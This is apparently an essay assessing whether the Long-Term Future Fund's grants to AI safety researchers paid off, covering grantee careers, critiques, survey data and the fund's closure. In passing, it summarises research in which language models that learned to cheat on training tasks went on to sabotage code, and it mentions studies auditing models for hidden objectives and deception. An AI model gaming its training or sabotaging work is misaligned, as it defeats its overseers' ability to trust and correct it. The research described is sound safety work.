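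MacDiarmid and Thiergart shared a $40,000 grant to turn finished research into academic papers. They had helped develop activation addition, which steers a language model by adding a chosen pattern to its internal activity as it runs. The managers liked the research but worried that better steering might also make AI more commercially useful and speed up its development. Two papers were online by the time of the payout report, though Zhang thought no journal or conference had published them yet.

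MacDiarmid then led a large study at Anthropic, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), which found that when language models learned to cheat on their training tasks, they also began to do worse things, such as sabotaging code. Thiergart spent two years at the alignment nonprofit MIRI, where she founded a team on the technical side of AI governance, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lisa Thiergart*. She then joined that institute to work on protecting AI companies from attacks by nation states. By 2026 she was running her own organisation for this purpose, Security Level 5, according to her MATS biography. She had been a MATS scholar in 2023 under Alex Turner, whom the fund had supported since 2019.

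McDougall, Griffin and Lucius Bushnaq received $125,000 in May 2022 to study why neural networks develop separate parts with separate functions. Further grants to Bushnaq and Griffin brought the total for this research to about $261,600. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) lists McDougall among its Anthropic authors. The references in *AuditBench* (2026) list Griffin as a co-author and also include the November 2025 post by Marks and others.

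At least five grantees worked on the same 2025 paper about auditing language models for hidden objectives. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) cites it with Marks as first author and Cunningham, Kirchner, MacDiarmid and Thomas among the co-authors. Kirchner's $10,000 grant had paid for a project at AI Safety Camp, a programme for newcomers.

Higher pay probably drew some people to companies. The fund often set stipends at about 70% of what it thought a grantee could earn in industry, and Parikh wrote that some grantees could make over $400,000 a year doing similar research at an AI company. Smith's stipend came to $80,000 a year.

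### Founders and a move into government

Hobbhahn received two grants in 2022, before he founded Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. One was $30,103 for his own AI safety research, and the other was $50,000 to pilot a programme that would help promising people get into the field faster. He then joined the winter 2022–23 MATS cohort, so it is hard to say how much the LTFF contributed to what followed. Rumbelow's grant was the seed money for Leap Laboratories, which makes the link much more direct. Foresight Institute's *MATS Research* lists both organisations as founded by MATS alumni.

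Some grantees moved from independent work into companies, but Jeffrey Ladish had worked on information security at Anthropic before he started Palisade Research, which demonstrates dangerous AI capabilities to policymakers and the public. The fund gave $98,000 in July 2023 for six months of his stipend and the organisation's costs.

Other new organisations had looser connections to the fund. In April 2024 it gave $100,000 to raise pay at Timaeus, which studies how neural networks develop during training. It also gave $72,827 for a workshop in Japan run by Conjecture, an AI safety company. Neither grant was for a founder's independent research. Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus and Lee Sharkey, who was at Apollo Research by 2023, are not among the named grantees of these years. They may never have had a grant, or they may be among the grantees whose names the reports leave out.

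Joseph Bloom's case has an unusually clear account of what would have happened without the grant. Bloom asked for $50,000 in early 2023 to study the inner workings of AI systems that learn by trial and error. Larsen expected that Bloom would otherwise look for funding elsewhere and then try for an engineering job at an AI safety organisation. Larsen thought such a job would generally be more productive than working alone and encouraged Bloom to apply for one. But Larsen also thought the competition was so strong that Bloom probably wouldn't get one, in which case the grant seemed well worth making.

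By March 2026 Bloom was on the Model Transparency team at the UK government's AI Security Institute. There, Golechha, Black and Bloom wrote *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), which followed up MacDiarmid's findings outside a company's own training process. MacDiarmid, also a former grantee, had produced those findings inside a company. Golechha, Black and Bloom released their code and models publicly.

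### Grantees in universities or working independently

For most of the 11 people whose current positions are unchecked, the last grant shows what they were doing at the time. Cole Wyeth was starting a year of his PhD at Waterloo. Zachary Furman had a $40,000 grant to work in Daniel Murfet's research group at the University of Melbourne, and Mukobi had PhD offers.

Others still depended on successive grants. David Udell received $100,000 in October 2022 and $80,000 in December 2023, which together covered two years of full-time alignment research. Bilal Chughtai received two grants totalling $90,544 for interpretability research. Thomas Kwa received $75,000 for six months of independent projects and $14,880 for research he had already done on what happens when an AI system pursues an imperfect measure of what people want. Drake Thomas also received $14,880 for research on that topic.

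Joshua Clymer's grant was by far the smallest, at $1,500 for renting computer chips. He used it for his first technical project in AI safety, which tested whether a model that learns to follow instructions on easy tasks will also follow them on hard ones. The resulting paper found that this doesn't happen naturally, even when the model has almost certainly learned the right answer.

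## Fund managers and critics on whether the grants paid off, 2023 to 2026

The fund's managers thought it had done well on the whole. When Asya Bergal stepped down as chair in 2023, she wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that her best guess was that the fund had been, and still was, "pretty (positively) impactful". She spelled this out after hearing that a draft made her sound negative, since most of the post was about slow replies and overstretched managers. Those problems affected how the fund treated applicants, but she had no particular reason to think its grant decisions had got worse.

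Bergal thought a number of grants had been "great" and named seven public grantees who stood out: Manifold Markets, a site for betting on future events; AXRP, a podcast about alignment research; the video maker Robert Miles; the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest; David Krueger; Vanessa Kosoy; and the training programme SERI MATS. Only Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, looks much like the independent researchers in the earlier rounds. Krueger's money went to a university group, and the ARM Fund's *Grants* page lists it as $200,000 for computing at Cambridge.

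One in seven is a small share for a fund that supported so many independent researchers, but Bergal was naming favourites, and a podcast is easier to remember than dozens of six-month stipends. MATS also trains researchers, so her list indirectly includes some of their work.

Her main reason for thinking the grants had made a difference was that people could apply at any time, for almost anything. She guessed that the fund therefore received good proposals that no other funder would have. That is plausible, but she didn't say which of the seven would otherwise have gone unfunded.

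### Money within a social circle

The former manager who replied to Bergal blamed busy managers' reliance on personal networks. This manager had left the fund because of other duties after FTX collapsed, then decided not to return, having become sceptical of a system that moved money "primarily within existing social circles with relatively little supervision". Managers had found it easy to fund effective altruists and rationalists (the community around LessWrong), and much harder to notice promising people outside those groups. Lack of time also pushed the fund towards individuals, because a new organisation with a large budget takes longer to vet.

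If this is right, the grants probably made less difference than the grantees' careers suggest. A grantee the managers already knew would often have had other people to recommend them for a job or another grant, and well-connected people find work more easily with or without a stipend.

The former manager wanted the fund to hire people with more time and less expertise. Bergal doubted this would work. When she had worked with evaluators she considered weaker, she couldn't tell whether to trust their summaries, so she read the whole application herself. She was sure a lower bar for managers would mean worse grants by her standards, but less sure whether faster decisions might make up for it.

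### Why a search for names proves little

In 2024, Linchuan Zhang argued that many people then doing useful work on existential risk owed a good part of their start to the LTFF. Zhang suggested checking this by searching for respected names together with "LTFF". The fund was old relative to the field, so if its support for newcomers had worked, the effect should be visible in who was working in the field.

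A match shows that the fund paid someone, but not what that person would have done without the money. Suppose the search finds 70 of 100 grantees in the field five years later. If 65 of them would have been there anyway, the grants added five people, but if only 20 would have been, the grants added 50.

Matches are also easy to find because so many people applied. Zhang called the LTFF the most obvious place, and sometimes the only place, to seek money for much technical safety research. A funder that supports a large share of a field's newcomers will have funded many who later succeed, even if its grants make no difference. But the lack of other funders is also the best argument on Zhang's side, because if there was nowhere else to apply, some people would have had to give up or wait without a grant.

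Zhang didn't present this as a complete case for the fund, which would require estimating cost-effectiveness and comparing other uses of the money. Zhang estimated that $1 million a year, enough to buy more than 200,000 mosquito nets, would pay for about ten person-years of work. Split evenly between training and full-time independent research, that might support five to ten people in training and two to five researchers.

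The fund was already moving away from beginners. Zhang expected it to make fewer career transition grants to them and more to successful mid-career people and people with some training, such as MATS scholars. Courses and mentoring programmes now provided much of the early training, and employers were hiring people sooner. Zhang also admitted that grantees often had a rather poor experience, and thought trainees gained a lot from having a mentor and an organisation around them.

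### Independent research or graduate school

A critic on the EA Forum objected to Adam Gleave's high bar for long-term independent research. The critic argued that graduate school could waste as much talent and make people as unhappy, and that it lasted five to ten times as long, so the fund should be five to ten times as hesitant to pay for it. The critic also objected that the fund had supported students who weren't working directly on the long-term future, saying this made a PhD look like the normal route.

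A fund manager replied that great things come out of independent research but it is a trap for some people, who can waste their abilities and have a bad time. The manager rejected the critic's arithmetic because many students who don't suit a PhD leave. The manager also did not regard graduate school as the default, and was fairly confident, without having counted, that the fund paid for many more people to do independent research than to attend graduate school.

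The critic then suggested telling independent researchers that they could stop whenever they liked and return the rest of the grant. The manager thought the fund had done this a few times.

Neither had figures on how people fared on the two routes. The critic was right that trying independent research for six months carries little risk, at least for someone who already knows how to do research and has a mentor. For others, the isolation that worried Gleave makes it riskier. Five years is also a long time to spend on a degree in a field that has changed this fast.

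### Whether a company job is a success

The best argument for counting company jobs as successes is that much technical safety research happens at AI companies. Zhang estimated that the companies' own safety teams paid for a large fraction of it. Some of this research, such as Monte MacDiarmid's study of cheating in Anthropic's own training process, would be very hard to do elsewhere.

A common worry is that people who join AI companies for safety reasons end up making AI more powerful. A fund manager who worked at ARC Evals, an organisation that tested AI models for dangerous abilities, looked at past advances made by people from the safety community. The manager thought the overwhelming majority came from people who had set out to improve capabilities, not from safety research with unintended uses. The main exception was some applied work on training models with human feedback. If so, a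 job on a safety team speeds up AI far less than a job elsewhere in the same company.

Zhang countered that companies already greatly influence how the public and the safety field discuss the risks, and that researchers outside them may find it easier to disagree or to point out that a company is acting irresponsibly. Zhang didn't think one small fund could balance the companies' influence, but thought having one that tried was much better than having none.

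In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, went much further in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, which he addressed to safety-minded staff. Their company jobs look most like successes on the other view, but anyone who accepts Bengio's advice would have to count several of the best-known careers among the fund's grantees as losses to independent research.

The grants may also have kept researchers from joining companies such as Anthropic. In 2023, the manager from ARC Evals, who had turned down an offer from Anthropic the previous December, guessed that the LTFF's shortage of money was leading more researchers to work there. The manager knew of people interviewing for Anthropic's capabilities teams just because they wanted a fairly secure job close to safety work. The fund couldn't afford to support all the applicants it wanted to, and the manager strongly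 suspected that a grant would have made many of those who missed out for this reason less likely to join such a company.

Another manager agreed that this was true while money was scarce, because the fund was then choosing among people whom Anthropic might well hire. With more money, it would also support people who were still learning, some of whom would be more likely to go on to advance capabilities. A stipend may therefore keep someone out of an AI company if they would otherwise have worked there, or lead them into one if they would otherwise have been an ordinary software engineer. Both managers were relying on impressions and conversations, and nobody has counted how often each outcome happens.

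Researchers who work outside the AI companies may also depend on them indirectly for funding. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspected that major donors such as Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz had much of their wealth tied to AI. If so, a collapse in the companies' value could end the grants that some of these researchers live on.

### Alumni of training programmes as a comparison

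The closest thing to a follow-up of similar people comes from training programmes. MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 responses. In its summary, MATS reports that 50 to 80% or more of respondents, depending on the cohort, worked at an AI safety organisation, but its table gives 83 to 100%. Responding was voluntary, and MATS warns that the respondents were heavily skewed towards engaged and successful people, so the survey is better evidence of how well alumni can do than of how they usually do.

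In the three oldest cohorts in the table, 18 of 20 respondents had received funding after MATS, compared with seven of 33 in the two newest. The real drop may be smaller, because newer alumni have had less time to win grants and the analysis counts a blank answer as a no. Even a smaller drop would fit Zhang's observation that employers were hiring people earlier.

Asked how MATS had helped them, 32 respondents named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. A stipend gives researchers time to build skills and a record, but it doesn't come with a mentor's reference. Results from MATS therefore can't simply be applied to LTFF grants, and many of the same people took part in MATS and received LTFF grants.

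Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covered a broader group, using 647 LinkedIn profiles of alumni from nine fellowships. About 80% still seemed to be working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. Clay called the figure directional because it relied on AI tools and quick personal judgements, used no formal definition of AI safety work, and missed anyone who hadn't listed the fellowship on LinkedIn. One reader was very surprised that the figure was so high.

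Clay estimated that about 4.5% of the alumni, around 30 people, worked at leading AI companies outside the explicit safety teams. If that is roughly right, some alumni do move from safety training to capabilities work, but fairly few. About 11% went on to do another fellowship, which Clay thought inefficient. A commenter saw nothing odd in this, arguing that a fellowship is more or less a career transition grant with mentoring and that some people need six months instead of three.

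Clay was still looking for a way to work out how many of these people would have entered the field without a fellowship. A grantmaker who replied to the post had also found fellowships puzzling to evaluate.

### The applicants the fund turned down

Rejected applicants could help show whether the grants paid off, but little public information exists about them. Richard Möhn is an exception. In *I'm leaving AI alignment* (rmoehn, 2020), he described four years of trying to become an alignment researcher from Kagoshima in southern Japan. The researcher Paul Christiano funded him for nine months, after which the LTFF and another fund rejected his applications.

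Möhn blamed only himself. He had a bachelor's degree in computer science and could build software, but he thought he lacked the mathematics, machine learning and research experience the work needed. He also lived far from other researchers and hadn't built strong enough relationships with people who could vouch for him. In a later note, he wrote that his biggest strategic mistake was probably chasing results and jobs from the start instead of learning the basics first.

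He planned to look for software work, which he enjoyed more because he could tell when a program worked. But within a year he was back in AI safety, coordinating applications for AI Safety Camp, and his forum profile (rmoehn) later listed his job as operations associate at Ashgro, which handles accounting, grants and staffing for AI safety projects. A grant in 2020 might have made him a researcher, or it might have postponed the same decision. We can't tell which from one person's story, and most rejected applicants never publish theirs.

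A proper test would compare people just above the funding threshold with people just below it. The managers' scores were rough, so an applicant who averaged 2.8 was probably about as promising as one who averaged 3.0, but with a threshold of 2.9, only the second got the money. If the two groups' careers diverged over the next five years, the grants would be a likely reason.

The Long-Term Future Fund had rejected many applicants who could be compared with those it funded. Bergal and colleagues reported 327 grants and an acceptance rate of 37.4% from January 2022 to April 2023, which implies roughly 550 rejections. About 330 of the rejected applicants had passed the first quick screening. The fund later published nine fictionalised applications close to the funding threshold, including $60,000 for six months of research on deception in language models and $6,000 for weekend work on interpretability.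 They read like projects the fund often supported, and one reader couldn't tell which had passed.

Only the fund or its parent organisation could set up such a study, because the scores and the names of rejected applicants are private. Researchers would have to:

- choose the range of scores and the outcomes before looking at anyone's career;
- contact both groups after, say, two and five years, so that people without a public profile are not lost;
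- record what other funding the rejected applicants found;
- have someone who doesn't know who got a grant judge the work.

If 80% of funded applicants and 65% of rejected ones were still in the field after five years, a study would need about 140 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. That might require pooling applicants from several years, during which the funding threshold changed. Fund managers may also have raised some scores above the threshold after deciding to fund the applicants, which would make the groups less alike.

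Even a good result would apply only to borderline grants. Under hits-based giving, most of the value might come from a few applicants who were well above the threshold and who have no obvious comparison group.

### Closure and the successor

The fund closed before anyone published such a study. In the Long-Term Future Fund's closing statement of 11 August 2026, Caleb Parikh did not say that the grants had failed. Other funders now ran large programmes for technical safety research and career transitions, and Parikh and the other managers wanted to do other things. Oliver Habryka, for example, had just started Lightcone Commons, a platform that helps donors choose projects and share the cost.

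Parikh also doubted that the field's greatest need was more hours of evaluation, even with billions of dollars on the way from AI company employees. Parikh thought it mattered more to notice important ideas that others had overlooked, and that full-time grantmakers spend too little time on research or building organisations to be good at that. The legal burden had also led Parikh to avoid some of the more unusual grants, because they created risk and extra work for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which houses the fund.

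About $3.7 million was left. The managers planned to spend about $2.8 million of it on existing applications and other long-term projects, mainly through Lightcone Commons, and to use the remaining $0.9 million or so to help start a successor. Lightcone agreed to waive its fees on the LTFF's money to avoid any appearance of a conflict of interest. A commenter approved but said the larger conflict was over who got the money, since in such a small field many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. The commenter considered this inevitable, and acceptable if everyone recognised it. Lightcone Commons has since decided its first round of grants.

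The successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has a full-time team led by Lowe Lundin. Individuals can still apply, and EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page gives a typical range of $10,000 to $150,000. But in its launch announcement, EA Funds argued that the field already has many ways to find and train people and too few organisations to employ them. The old fund's many stipends for newcomers addressed a shortage of trained people, which the new fund considers less pressing.

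The new fund also relies on hits-based giving, and EA Funds expects most of its grants to achieve little or nothing. Donors who accept this would need to judge the fund by how large its successes were and whether those projects would have happened anyway, rather than by the share of grants that work out.

The new fund says its team tracks the outcomes of applications, so it could in principle also follow the people it rejects. It promised a first quarterly report before the end of 2026 but had apparently not published one by early December. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* page doesn't yet recommend the fund, because the organisation hasn't evaluated it.
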